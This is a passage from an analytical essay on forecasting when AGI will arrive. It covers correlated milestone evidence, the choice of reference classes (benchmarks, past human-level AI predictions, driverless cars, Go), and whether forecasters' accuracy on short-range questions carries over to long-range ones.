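But a shared cause is also the main reason early milestones are relevant to AGI. If ten milestones came early because AI research is moving faster than expected, AGI should come earlier too. Had each come early for a separate reason, the forecaster would have learned very little beyond those ten tasks.

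We can see both effects by extending the earlier model, in which milestones and AGI share a pace of progress. The forecaster expects AGI in 30 years and each of ten milestones in 8 years, but all ten arrive after 3 years. The table shows the new median for AGI, counted from the date of the original forecasts, under different assumptions about the sources of uncertainty in the milestone dates. Any uncertainty not listed is separate for each milestone.

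| Source of the uncertainty about milestone dates | AGI median after one early milestone | AGI median after ten |
|---|---|---|
| 27% from the shared pace | 23 years | 14 years |
| 80% from the shared pace | 14 years | 12 years |
| 27% from the shared pace, 53% from a cause that affects only benchmarks | 23 years | 22 years |

When pace accounts for 80% of the uncertainty, the ten milestones are so highly correlated that they provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. The first milestone accounts for most of the shift in the AGI median, and the other nine together bring it forward by only two more years. When pace accounts for 27%, each milestone is weaker evidence, but the errors are less correlated, so the other nine together bring the median forward by nine more years.

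Ten early milestones add almost no evidence of faster AI progress in general if they are correlated mostly because of something that affects only benchmarks. One possible cause is a training method that works only on problems with answers a computer can check. To distinguish this cause from faster general progress, forecasters need results on other kinds of work, not more benchmarks of the same kind. For example, slow progress at organising a wedding is more informative than another high score in mathematics.

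### Bad luck or a bad method

In November 2026 Alexander called AI a "forecasting anomaly", because techniques that work well in other fields seem to fail there. He wrote that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. But he reported that some experts don't think there is a problem.

Those experts' forecasts are easier to defend than a long list of misses would suggest, because their errors are correlated. Todd tended to forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster new one, which was sensible if both seemed about equally likely to continue. But whichever trend continued, nearly all of those forecasts would miss in the same direction, so dozens of misses could come from one reasonable guess.

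AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, according to Alexander, but they have underestimated AI progress too. Perhaps nobody could have predicted it well from the available evidence, or perhaps the AI forecasters learned from human writing to be sceptical of rapid change. Their agreement with humans fits both explanations, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

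AI specialists have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters, Astral Codex Ten notes, which counts against the superforecasters' method. Alexander cites this record to explain why he hasn't given up on a US–China treaty to slow AI down, though the two AI forecasting systems gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. But the specialists' advantage may also result from one surprise. When AI speeds up, a group that expects faster progress will beat a more cautious group on almost every AI question. On climate technology, where progress was slow, expecting faster progress made the experts less accurate.

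Luck becomes a weaker explanation if forecasters keep making the same error after seeing the results. A forecaster who learns fully from one year's surprise should be about equally likely to overestimate or underestimate progress the next year. Three misses in the same direction over three separate periods are therefore much stronger evidence of a bad method than three misses in one year.

Superforecasters underestimated AI benchmark progress in the 2022 tournament and AI revenue in the later LEAP survey. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. If we treat these as three independent rounds by one group, an unbiased group would have a one in eight chance of underestimating AI in all three. But the last two rounds both covered the second half of 2026, so they aren't fully independent, and the evidence of bias is weaker than three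 independent rounds would provide.

The misses also haven't been universal. Jacob Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd forecast benchmark results for 2023 well, and AI Digest's respondents did the same for most of the 2025 benchmarks they forecast. These forecasters followed AI closely, and their success suggests that good forecasts of AI progress are possible, at least a year ahead.

Some errors clearly came from faulty methods. Todd added percentage points when he should have multiplied, and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament at first overlooked a record score. Sempere points out that long-range questions give forecasters few chances to predict, check the result and improve. This makes it easy to keep a bad habit when forecasting AGI, but it hardly excuses repeated errors about next year's benchmarks, because those results arrive soon enough to learn from.

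## Choosing past cases for comparison

A forecaster learning from past errors has to decide which ones are relevant to AGI. Forecasts of benchmark scores have often underestimated progress, but forecasts of human-level machines overestimated it for decades, and company leaders have missed most of their deadlines. Each record could serve as a reference class, a set of past cases used to predict a new one, but they imply very different corrections to the same AGI date.

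### Forecasting from similar cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team that was writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli high schools. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, about a year into the project he asked everyone how much longer a draft would take. The answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done from that point. Fox, who had shared the team's optimism until then, said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years.

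Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called the team's own estimate the inside view and the estimate based on other teams the outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The record of similar cases gives a baseline, which the forecaster adjusts for anything unusual about the new case. Fox, for example, thought the team was slightly below average. Kahneman says the match between the class and the eight years the project actually took was a fluke, and that a well-chosen class can be expected to give only a rough idea.

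The baseline should also include the teams that gave up. If 40% of teams never finish, then half of all teams have finished only once five-sixths of the successful ones have, so the median is near the slow end of the seven-to-ten-year range. An AGI forecast that assumes AGI will arrive similarly leaves out the possibility that it never does.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its three steps: finding a class of similar past projects, working out the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new project in that distribution. For British road projects, he used 172 completed roads. A planner who accepts an even chance of going over budget should add 15% to the estimated cost, and one who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should add 32%. The figures for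 rail are 40% and 57%.

The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. Reviewers using Flyvbjerg's figures estimated that the project would need a budget of £357 million for an even chance of covering its costs, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

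Roads suit this method because there are many finished ones and planners keep making the same error. Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts did not become more accurate over 70 years. AI forecasters have far fewer results to work with, and their errors have gone in both directions. Flyvbjerg concedes that good comparisons are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the past, and both limits apply to AGI.

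### One event, many classes

Suppose we want the probability that a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons will live to 80. Smokers, marathon runners and 50-year-olds have different survival rates, and few people share this combination of traits, so it's unclear which group's rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects every account of probability that gives real guidance, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Subjective probabilities also depend on how we describe the case, so forecasters can't avoid the problem by calling their probabilities subjective.

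*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that the problem is less severe for someone who makes many predictions at once, though it remains for a single case. Forecasters can check and correct a method on hundreds of benchmark questions, but they will get only one answer to when AGI first arrives.

People can also claim to use a reference class when they are doing something else. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists methods that Kokotajlo had heard people call the outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to surveys, averaging several methods, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class. His outside-view and inside-view lists both include Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when AI will arrive from the computing power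 it might need.

Kokotajlo worries that people trust these other methods because of evidence for using reference classes. Someone who doubles their estimate of the time until AGI because "things take longer than people expect" has corrected for one bias by intuition and ignored any others. He also rejects the argument that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI arrive. He thinks this is backwards, since the outside view works best when there are many earlier cases.

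He recommends dropping the term and naming the method instead. A critical reviewer of the post replied that the distinction is useful and that people should ask each other what they mean. Another reader uses "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either is better. All three accept that the label alone doesn't justify a forecast. A forecaster who uses a class of past cases to estimate an AGI date should be able to list those cases and say how they turned out.

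### How the class can decide the answer

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 has a median of 2050 for AGI, 24 years away, and wants to correct it using the record of past forecasts. They would multiply the 24 years by the ratio of actual to predicted waits in the reference class.

| Past events in the class | Corrected wait | New median |
|---|---|---|
| Took half the predicted time | 12 years | 2038 |
| Took the predicted time on average | 24 years | 2050 |
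| Took twice the predicted time | 48 years | 2074 |

The ratios are illustrative, but real classes differ by at least this much. The forecaster knows the same things about AI in all three rows, so the choice of class alone moves the median by 36 years.

### The rival classes

People who expect AGI soon often point to AI benchmark forecasts since 2021, many of which underestimated the speed of progress. In the most extreme case, forecasters expected a score of about 50% on MATH to take four years, and it took less than one. But forecasts for 2023 and for most of the 2025 benchmarks were fairly accurate, so even this reference class doesn't support a ratio of actual to forecast time as low as a quarter.

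Forecasts of human-level AI have a worse record, and they have erred in the opposite direction, by predicting it too early. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 such predictions made since 1950. The predicted dates were often 50 years apart. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, and non-experts chose that range about as often (13 of 33). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had placed AI about as far ahead as the others did. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped, and concluded that everyone should be much less certain about AI dates.

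Some early predictions were very specific. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978. By 1970 he had moved a similar prediction to about 1994.

Until AGI exists, a forecast of its arrival can be proven wrong only if the predicted date was too early, so the record of failed forecasts doesn't by itself justify a large correction toward later dates. A 1970 forecast of 2100 may turn out to be decades too late, but nobody can count that error yet. Milestone forecasts have the opposite selection effect, because early arrivals are counted first.

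The early optimism was also less universal than people remember. Muehlhauser (2016) traced the best-known predictions to their sources and found that later writers often exaggerated them. A 1970 magazine article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected adult human-level AI to take more than 50 years, and they were right. Muehlhauser also examined 65 predictions from a collection built on the one Armstrong and Sotala used. About 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012, so a broader search might have found a different pattern.

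People who expect AI to spread slowly prefer to compare it with the deployment of other technologies, as Narayanan and Kapoor do with electricity. Driverless cars are the closest recent case. In 2004, the best vehicle in a desert race run by a US military research agency covered less than eight miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a course of about 130 miles. Even so, it took another 15 years for driverless taxis to open to the general public. Waymo, which began as a Google project, did this in 2020, but only around Phoenix.

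The Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted in 2012 that ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years. Waymo's Phoenix service took eight years, a ratio of actual to predicted time of 1.6. San Francisco, where Waymo opened to everyone in 2024, took nearly 12 years, a ratio of more than two. The ratio therefore depends on how widely available a technology has to be before it counts as deployed. Brin's prediction also belongs to at least three classes: AI forecasts, deployment forecasts and company leaders' forecasts.

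Whether the deployment class is relevant depends on what "AGI" means in the forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that in Grace's latest survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Driverless cars are a better guide to the second date than to the first, since much of their delay came from regulation, road testing and building up a service.

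Company leaders' predictions have mostly been too early, and Flyvbjerg's work suggests why this class may need its own correction. He distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately make a project look better to win funding. Cities competing for rail money have a reason to understate costs, and AI companies competing for investment may have a similar reason to promise early dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is sceptical of that forecast. Company leaders' poor record is a reason to discount Anthropic's date, but it is little help in judging a median of 2050 from someone with no financial stake in the forecast.

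### Base rates for economic transformations

A forecaster can also ignore AI forecasts and ask how often anything has transformed the whole economy. The usual examples are farming and industry, two transformations in roughly 10,000 years. If such a transformation were equally likely in every year, the chance of one in any 24-year period would be about 0.5%.

The economist Robin Hanson used much the same history to argue that another transformation is due, because the gaps between earlier ones were shrinking. Armstrong and Sotala tested models like this by asking whether they would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. They found that Hanson's model conflicts with many plausible assumptions about how technology and society develop. These few cases can support both 0.5% and "due soon", so they provide little evidence about the date.

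Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* takes a more careful approach. Epoch AI, in a review of AI timeline models, rated it the best of those based on the outside view. In its simplest form, the model treats each year of AI research since 1956 as an attempt that could have produced AGI but didn't. If *p* is the chance we would have given the first year, and *n* years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

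*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1).

Davidson chose *p* using reference classes that included other hard technological goals, and his central value was about 1 in 300. After 70 years without AGI, that value gives a 24/393, or about 6%, chance of AGI by 2050. If *p* is 1 in 100, the chance is about 12%. Both are far below the 50% chance given by a forecaster whose median is 2050.

Epoch AI found that outside-view models generally gave later dates than inside-view ones such as Cotra's, which had a median of 2052. One reason is that the simple version of Davidson's formula doesn't account for what AI can already do, so it gives the same answer whether AI researchers made no progress in those 70 years or came close to succeeding. That makes it a reasonable starting point before looking at evidence about AI, but a poor final forecast.

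### Go as a historical test

Go was once the standard example of a game too subtle for computers. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut suggested that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat the best humans. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take about ten more years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

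Almost anyone would count AlphaGo as a milestone that arrived early, and enough time has passed to see what came next. Progress on similar tasks was rapid. By the end of 2017, a successor had taught itself to beat the best chess programs. AlphaGo had improved through reinforcement learning, the method that later helped language models such as o3 with mathematics and programming. In all these cases, a computer can check whether the result is right, so the system can practise on its own.

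The Go win was a poor guide to AI's progress on other tasks, including some games. Seven years later, according to Alexander, AI still couldn't do several tasks from Grace's 2016 survey, such as beating beginners at half of Atari games after only 20 minutes of training or assembling any Lego set. The language models that changed the field in those years came mainly from training on huge amounts of text, and the Go win gave little reason to expect that.

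A forecaster in 2016 who used Go as the only past case for comparison would have been badly wrong about AGI. Computers mastered Go in about a fifth of the time Coulom expected. Researchers surveyed that year gave a median estimate of 45 years for machines to outperform people at every task. A fifth of that is nine years, which would have put AGI in 2025.

Other single cases give equally extreme answers when we apply them to a 2050 median held in 2026.

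| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | 2050 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 10 years | 40 years | 2122 |
| Driverless rides for ordinary people (Brin, 2012) | 5 years | 8 years | 2064 |
| About 50% on MATH (Hypermind, 2021) | 4 years | 1 year | 2032 |
| Computer Go champion (Coulom, 2014) | 10 years | 2 years | 2031 |

Computers reached champion level in chess 30 years later than predicted and in Go about eight years earlier, though both are board games with exact rules. The chess case also shows that a milestone can mean less than researchers expected. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, some early researchers believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. But computers became chess champions without anyone learning much about general intelligence.

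### Two misses or the wider record

Eli Lifland, a member of the Samotsvety team, faced this choice in 2022 when he reviewed his own forecasts. He had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. In response, he moved his median for olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033 and his median for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050.

A reader thought he should expect human-level AI sooner, since his AI forecasts all seemed to have been too slow. Lifland replied that these were only a few data points. The wider record of AI questions on Metaculus gave weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not enough to strongly outweigh the rest.

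The reader also suggested relying more on general rates of technological progress, because detailed arguments about AI had done so badly. A rough list of when people had solved grand technical challenges suggested a median of about 35 years, or 2057. The reader would have moved that date earlier because machine learning was advancing quickly. The same misses therefore led the reader to two classes of past cases, one pointing to an earlier date than Lifland's and the other, before adjustment, to a later one.

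Lifland was right that two results shouldn't outweigh dozens, especially since the MATH and MMLU forecasts probably went wrong for related reasons. But the Metaculus record was not a very good comparison either. It included 41 yes-or-no questions about whether an AI development would happen by a deadline. The median forecaster expected about 17 to happen, and 11 did. All the deadlines were less than a year away, and half were within 77 days, so the questions mostly tested whether forecasters expected too much in the next few months. According to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a later Metaculus analysis of 152 AI questions found that the crowd did better than chance but worse than on the site's questions in general. We can't use that measure of accuracy to decide whether to move a date earlier or later.

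Lifland would have forecast the olympiad better with the benchmark class. AI won gold in 2025, eight years before his revised median forecast. It is still unclear which class was better for forecasting transformative AI.

### Criteria for choosing

The past cases in a class should be the same kind of event as the one being forecast. Benchmark dates are a closer comparison than the spread of electricity for a forecast of when AI will gain a particular capability, but electricity is closer for a forecast of when all work will be automated. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that takes steady effort from progress that needs a new idea, such as solving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, whose timing is much harder to predict. Someone who thinks AGI needs only more computing power and engineering can therefore justify a different class from someone who thinks it needs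 a new idea.

The predicted wait should also be similar. Few past cases meet this condition for a forecast 24 years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past long-range forecasts and found many too vague to score. Forecasters who need numbers therefore tend to use benchmark questions that resolved within a year or two instead.

The past forecasts should also come from the same kind of forecaster as the forecast being updated. Superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress and company leaders have mostly overestimated it, so their forecasts need correcting in opposite directions.

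A class also needs enough cases, and correlated ones count for less. One way to allow for this is to apply only part of the correction. If *m* is the effective number of results, *s* is the typical spread of individual errors and *b* is the size of lasting bias the forecaster thought plausible beforehand (both on a logarithmic scale), the share of the correction to apply is

*m* / (*m* + *s*²/*b*²).

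If *s* is twice *b* and events in the class took half the predicted time, then with two independent results the share is one-third and the median moves from 2050 to 2045. With 30 results, the share is 88% and the median moves to 2039 instead.

Forecasters should choose the reference class before they know how its cases turned out, or at least by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcomes. It is easy to select by outcome by mistake, whether the cases are people or events. In Matthews, *The AI people have been right a lot*, a former sceptic describes acquaintances who bet their careers on AI about a decade ago and were right that it would be hugely important. These people came to mind because they succeeded. A fair test would begin with everyone who made a similar bet on an emerging technology at the time, including those whose technology failed.

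No reference class for AGI meets all these criteria. Benchmark forecasts provide the most cases but cover short periods. Forecasts of human-level AI concern the right event, but so far only those that predicted it too early can have been proven wrong. A forecaster can instead use several classes and weight each by how well it fits.

Combining the full distributions is better than averaging the dates. Suppose the three classes in the first example give medians of 2038, 2050 and 2074, each with the same spread as the distant event in the earlier model for dates. Averaging the medians gives 2054. Combining the distributions with equal weights leaves the median at 2050 but widens the 90% interval from 6–90 years to 5–120 years, because it now includes uncertainty about which class is right. Weighting the classes 60%, 30% and 10%, with the most weight on the class whose events came early, moves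 the median to about 2043.

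## Whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long ones

A forecaster's own record can also serve as a set of past cases. If one person has predicted the last few years of AI well and another badly, we should put more trust in the first person's AGI date only if accuracy carries over from short questions to long ones. People who did well on one set of short questions might have been lucky, or their skill might fade as the dates get further away. Even if the skill lasts, it helps us choose between long-range forecasts only if accurate forecasters' long-range forecasts differ from everybody else's.

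### Skill on short questions

Organisers of large forecasting tournaments selected the most accurate participants as superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of participants who had volunteered out of interest in forecasting. Their pooled forecasts had a Brier score, a measure of error, of 0.146, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 for regular forecasters.

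Forecasters picked for good scores have probably also had some luck, and luck doesn't last, so a fair test uses questions that came after they were picked. Metaculus runs such a test when the professional forecasters it recruits for their records compete against AI systems, or bots. In the summer of 2026, the ten professionals faced 274 bots and took the top four places and six of the top ten (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Their skill held up on new questions, though the contest doesn't show how far ahead of other people they would have been.

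Telling a good forecaster from a better one takes many questions. Suppose 38 unrelated events each have a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% every time while another says 40%. The first forecaster's probabilities are correct, but the second will get the better Brier score if 14 or more of the events happen, which is nearly a quarter of the time. With a thousand such questions, the second forecaster's chance of scoring better falls below one in a thousand. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, estimates in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* that separating a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

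### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

Nearly all of this evidence covers short periods. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser notes that most forecasts in the project that produced the superforecasters looked only one to six months ahead. He wanted to know how accurate past forecasts of ten years or more had been, but mainly found that it is difficult to learn much from them.

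Many long-range forecasts are too vague to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Other forecasts are precise but have no stated confidence level. In 1972 someone predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370, but without a range we can't tell whether a miss of 10 should have surprised the forecaster.

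The forecasts also usually lack a baseline. Someone who predicts only easy things will be right most of the time, so an accuracy score means little unless we know how well a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, would have done on the same questions. Forecasters had little reason to try hard, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check the results. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts to avoid these problems, but it had many of them too.

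A poor record of this kind doesn't show that long-range forecasting fails. Muehlhauser found a smaller drop in expert accuracy in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's early research than he had assumed from hearing the claim, sometimes made about that research, that accuracy falls to chance within five years. Most of the forecasts that Tetlock called long-term also covered only three to five years, because few longer ones had come due.

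### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

The last of the 25-year forecasts Tetlock collected came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered a similar set of questions, along with 40 about whether countries would split up or have their borders redrawn.

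The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, but not so slowly that anyone could predict them. Over 25 years, the event happened in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. Fifteen of the forecasters specialised in nuclear weapons and nine in borders or secession. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column is for a rule that assigned every question a probability equal to the actual frequency of events over that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

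| Subject and period | Specialists | Other forecasters | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Nuclear specialists had given an average probability of 72% to countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to countries that did not. Forecasters from other fields had given 52% and 13%. For border changes that happened, specialists had given an average of 37% and non-specialists 41%.

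Error also grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Some growth is unavoidable, because more happens in 25 years than in five. But between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the frequency rule's error grew by 0.08 on both subjects, while the nuclear specialists' error grew by only 0.03 and the border specialists' by 0.09. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still had half the rule's error. The border specialists' error was about a third lower than the rule's at ten years, but most of that advantage was gone by 25 years.

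Forecasting accuracy doesn't fade at one fixed rate as questions get longer. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear specialists did well because the engineering behind a bomb is well understood, whereas political science has no comparable account of why borders move. If so, someone who thinks AGI mainly requires more computing power should expect accuracy on short AI questions to carry over further than someone who thinks AGI depends on an unpredictable discovery. These results don't show which view of AGI is right.

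The evidence for carry-over is also weaker than it looks in the table. All the nuclear events came from three countries, and two of them, India and Pakistan, held their tests in the same year. Pakistan's 1998 tests counted in the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so anyone who had rated Pakistan a serious risk scored better on all three. Good 5-year forecasters would look good at 25 years partly for that reason. Forecasters had about a minute for each country and could only choose probabilities in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

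Tetlock and colleagues extended the trends in accuracy beyond 25 years. They projected that nuclear specialists would still beat someone who answered 50% to every question a century out, while border forecasters would fall to that level just after 50 years. That level is easy to beat when events are rare. Answering 50% always scores 0.25, but predicting no change at all would have scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons over 25 years.

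Even so, the results are better than Tetlock expected. Sempere quotes him writing in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious things and lucky hits.

### A million crowd forecasts

A much larger study covers periods of hours to years. A team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, as Avi Blizovsky (2026) describes on the Israeli science site Hayadan. *PNAS* published the results in 2026. The team's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, even early on, when forecasters had little information.

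These results are for crowds, so we can't infer from them whether a person who has been accurate will stay accurate. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If 12% of the countries on a list will develop nuclear weapons, a crowd that gives every country a 12% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though it rates Pakistan and Sweden as equally likely to do so.

The averages also hid consistent errors in some subjects. Crowds overestimated the probability of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. On AI benchmarks, by contrast, forecasters have more often expected too little progress. But the technology result does match the Metaculus questions that Lifland relied on in 2022, where the crowd had also expected too much. Many technology questions are about whether something will happen by a deadline, and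 those may attract more optimism than questions about a score. A forecaster who used the general technology record to correct AI benchmark forecasts would have lowered them and made the errors worse.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The 2022 existential risk tournament (XPT) most directly compares short-range accuracy with long-range beliefs about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute designed it to compare people's accuracy on questions resolving around 2024, 2030 and 2050. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute then checked whether the participants who were most accurate on those 38 gave different forecasts of the risks to humanity by 2100 than the other participants.

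The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. It also divided participants into four groups by accuracy, and the more accurate groups did not consistently give either high or low estimates of risk.

The experts and superforecasters also did not differ clearly in accuracy. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the tournament's 3rd percentile. Because nearly everyone in the tournament was fairly good, their accuracy varied little, which makes it hard to tell whether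 accuracy is related to anything else.

Short-range skill could still be useful for long-range questions even if short-range accuracy is uncorrelated with long-range beliefs. Nobody knows yet what will happen by 2100, so the institute could compare short-range accuracy only with beliefs about long-range questions, not with accuracy on them. Suppose the true risk is 2%, accurate forecasters all say between 1% and 3%, and less accurate ones are scattered evenly above and below that range. The correlation between accuracy and belief would be zero, although skill had carried over very well. To detect this, we would need to check whether accurate forecasters agree with one another more than inaccurate ones do.

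A strong correlation would also have been ambiguous. Most unlikely events don't happen within three years, so a habit of giving low probabilities helps forecasters score well on short questions. If accurate forecasters had also given low risks for 2100, that habit might have produced both their accuracy and their low estimates, and the estimates could still be wrong.

The nuclear forecasters of 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave 5% within ten years and non-specialists gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. But for the next 100 years the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate didn't help in choosing between these nearly identical forecasts. And if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73.

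*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) found a similar result on a different subject. It asked experts about computers that might have subjective experiences, and tested how well each person could predict the answers of others in the same field. Of about 50 correlations between this kind of accuracy and people's own beliefs, four were significant at the 5% level, compared with the two or three expected by chance, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. This adds little to the tournament's result, because predicting colleagues' opinions is a different skill from predicting events.

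### How noise hides a connection

Chance affects any score based on 38 questions, and it pulls a correlation toward zero. If *r* is the correlation we would find with perfect measurements, the one we should expect to see is

*r* × √(*R*_A × *R*_B),

where *R*_A is the reliability of the accuracy scores and *R*_B the reliability of the stated beliefs. Reliability is the share of the differences between people that reflects something lasting rather than luck.

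For accuracy scores, it depends on the number of questions *n* and on how strongly people's scores on one question correlate with their scores on another, *c*:

*R*_A = *nc* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

A single question is a very weak measure of skill, so *c* is small. If *c* is 0.02, a 38-question score has a reliability of 0.44, and a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.2, even if people stated their beliefs perfectly. With 1,000 questions, it would be measured as 0.29.

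The number of participants adds further uncertainty. The margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about 0.15 in either direction with all 169 people, and about 0.19 with only the 110 or so who finished the tournament. With the smaller group, a correlation that noise had reduced from 0.3 to 0.2 would barely be detectable. Under the assumed value of 0.02, the tournament's results make a strong connection between accuracy and risk beliefs unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

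The 38 questions also contain less information than their number suggests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is partly why simple algorithms did so well. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% beats one who said 5% by only 0.0024 on the Brier score. On the MATH question, the experts beat the superforecasters by about 0.2, so a few surprising results can decide who looks accurate.

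One reason to look at accuracy on AI questions separately is that the experts' advantage on AI and their larger errors on climate technology partly cancel in the overall score. Accuracy on AI alone may therefore be connected with beliefs about AI risk even though overall accuracy isn't. But there were only four AI benchmark questions, and their errors were related, so a correlation based on them would be even noisier than one based on the overall score. It might also reflect one shared belief, that AI is advancing quickly, more than skill.

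Short questions also can't separate two camps that expect the same things in the short term. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones. If people agree about 2024 and disagree about 2100, the results for 2024 have a likelihood ratio near 1 and are almost no evidence of which camp is right.

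### From technology to politics

Long-range forecasts about AI also cover subjects where a good record of forecasting benchmarks may not help. Nardo argues that how AI turns out will increasingly depend on politics and culture, which the people who foresaw AI's technical progress have predicted less well. Forecasters can't extend a steady trend to predict whether the US and China will negotiate or how voters will react to an accident.

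Most of Nardo's examples come from Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kokotajlo correctly expected AI assistants to be everywhere by 2026 and chatbots to talk about their feelings. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI persuasion that would shift people's political views, and an internet divided into ideological blocs. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, has a similar record. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

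Two scenarios with an author in common are a small sample, and scenarios don't give probabilities. Kokotajlo might have given some of the political developments only a 30% chance, in which case missing them is only weak evidence of poor judgement. The division between technological and other forecasts isn't perfectly clean either, since he correctly predicted that by 2023 revenue would be high enough to pay for $100 million training runs, which is as much a forecast about business as about technology.

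Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 scenario, even though a team spent months on it and it looked two years ahead instead of five. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics. The lower precision could also be an improvement, since a forecaster who has learned how uncertain something is should give a wider range.

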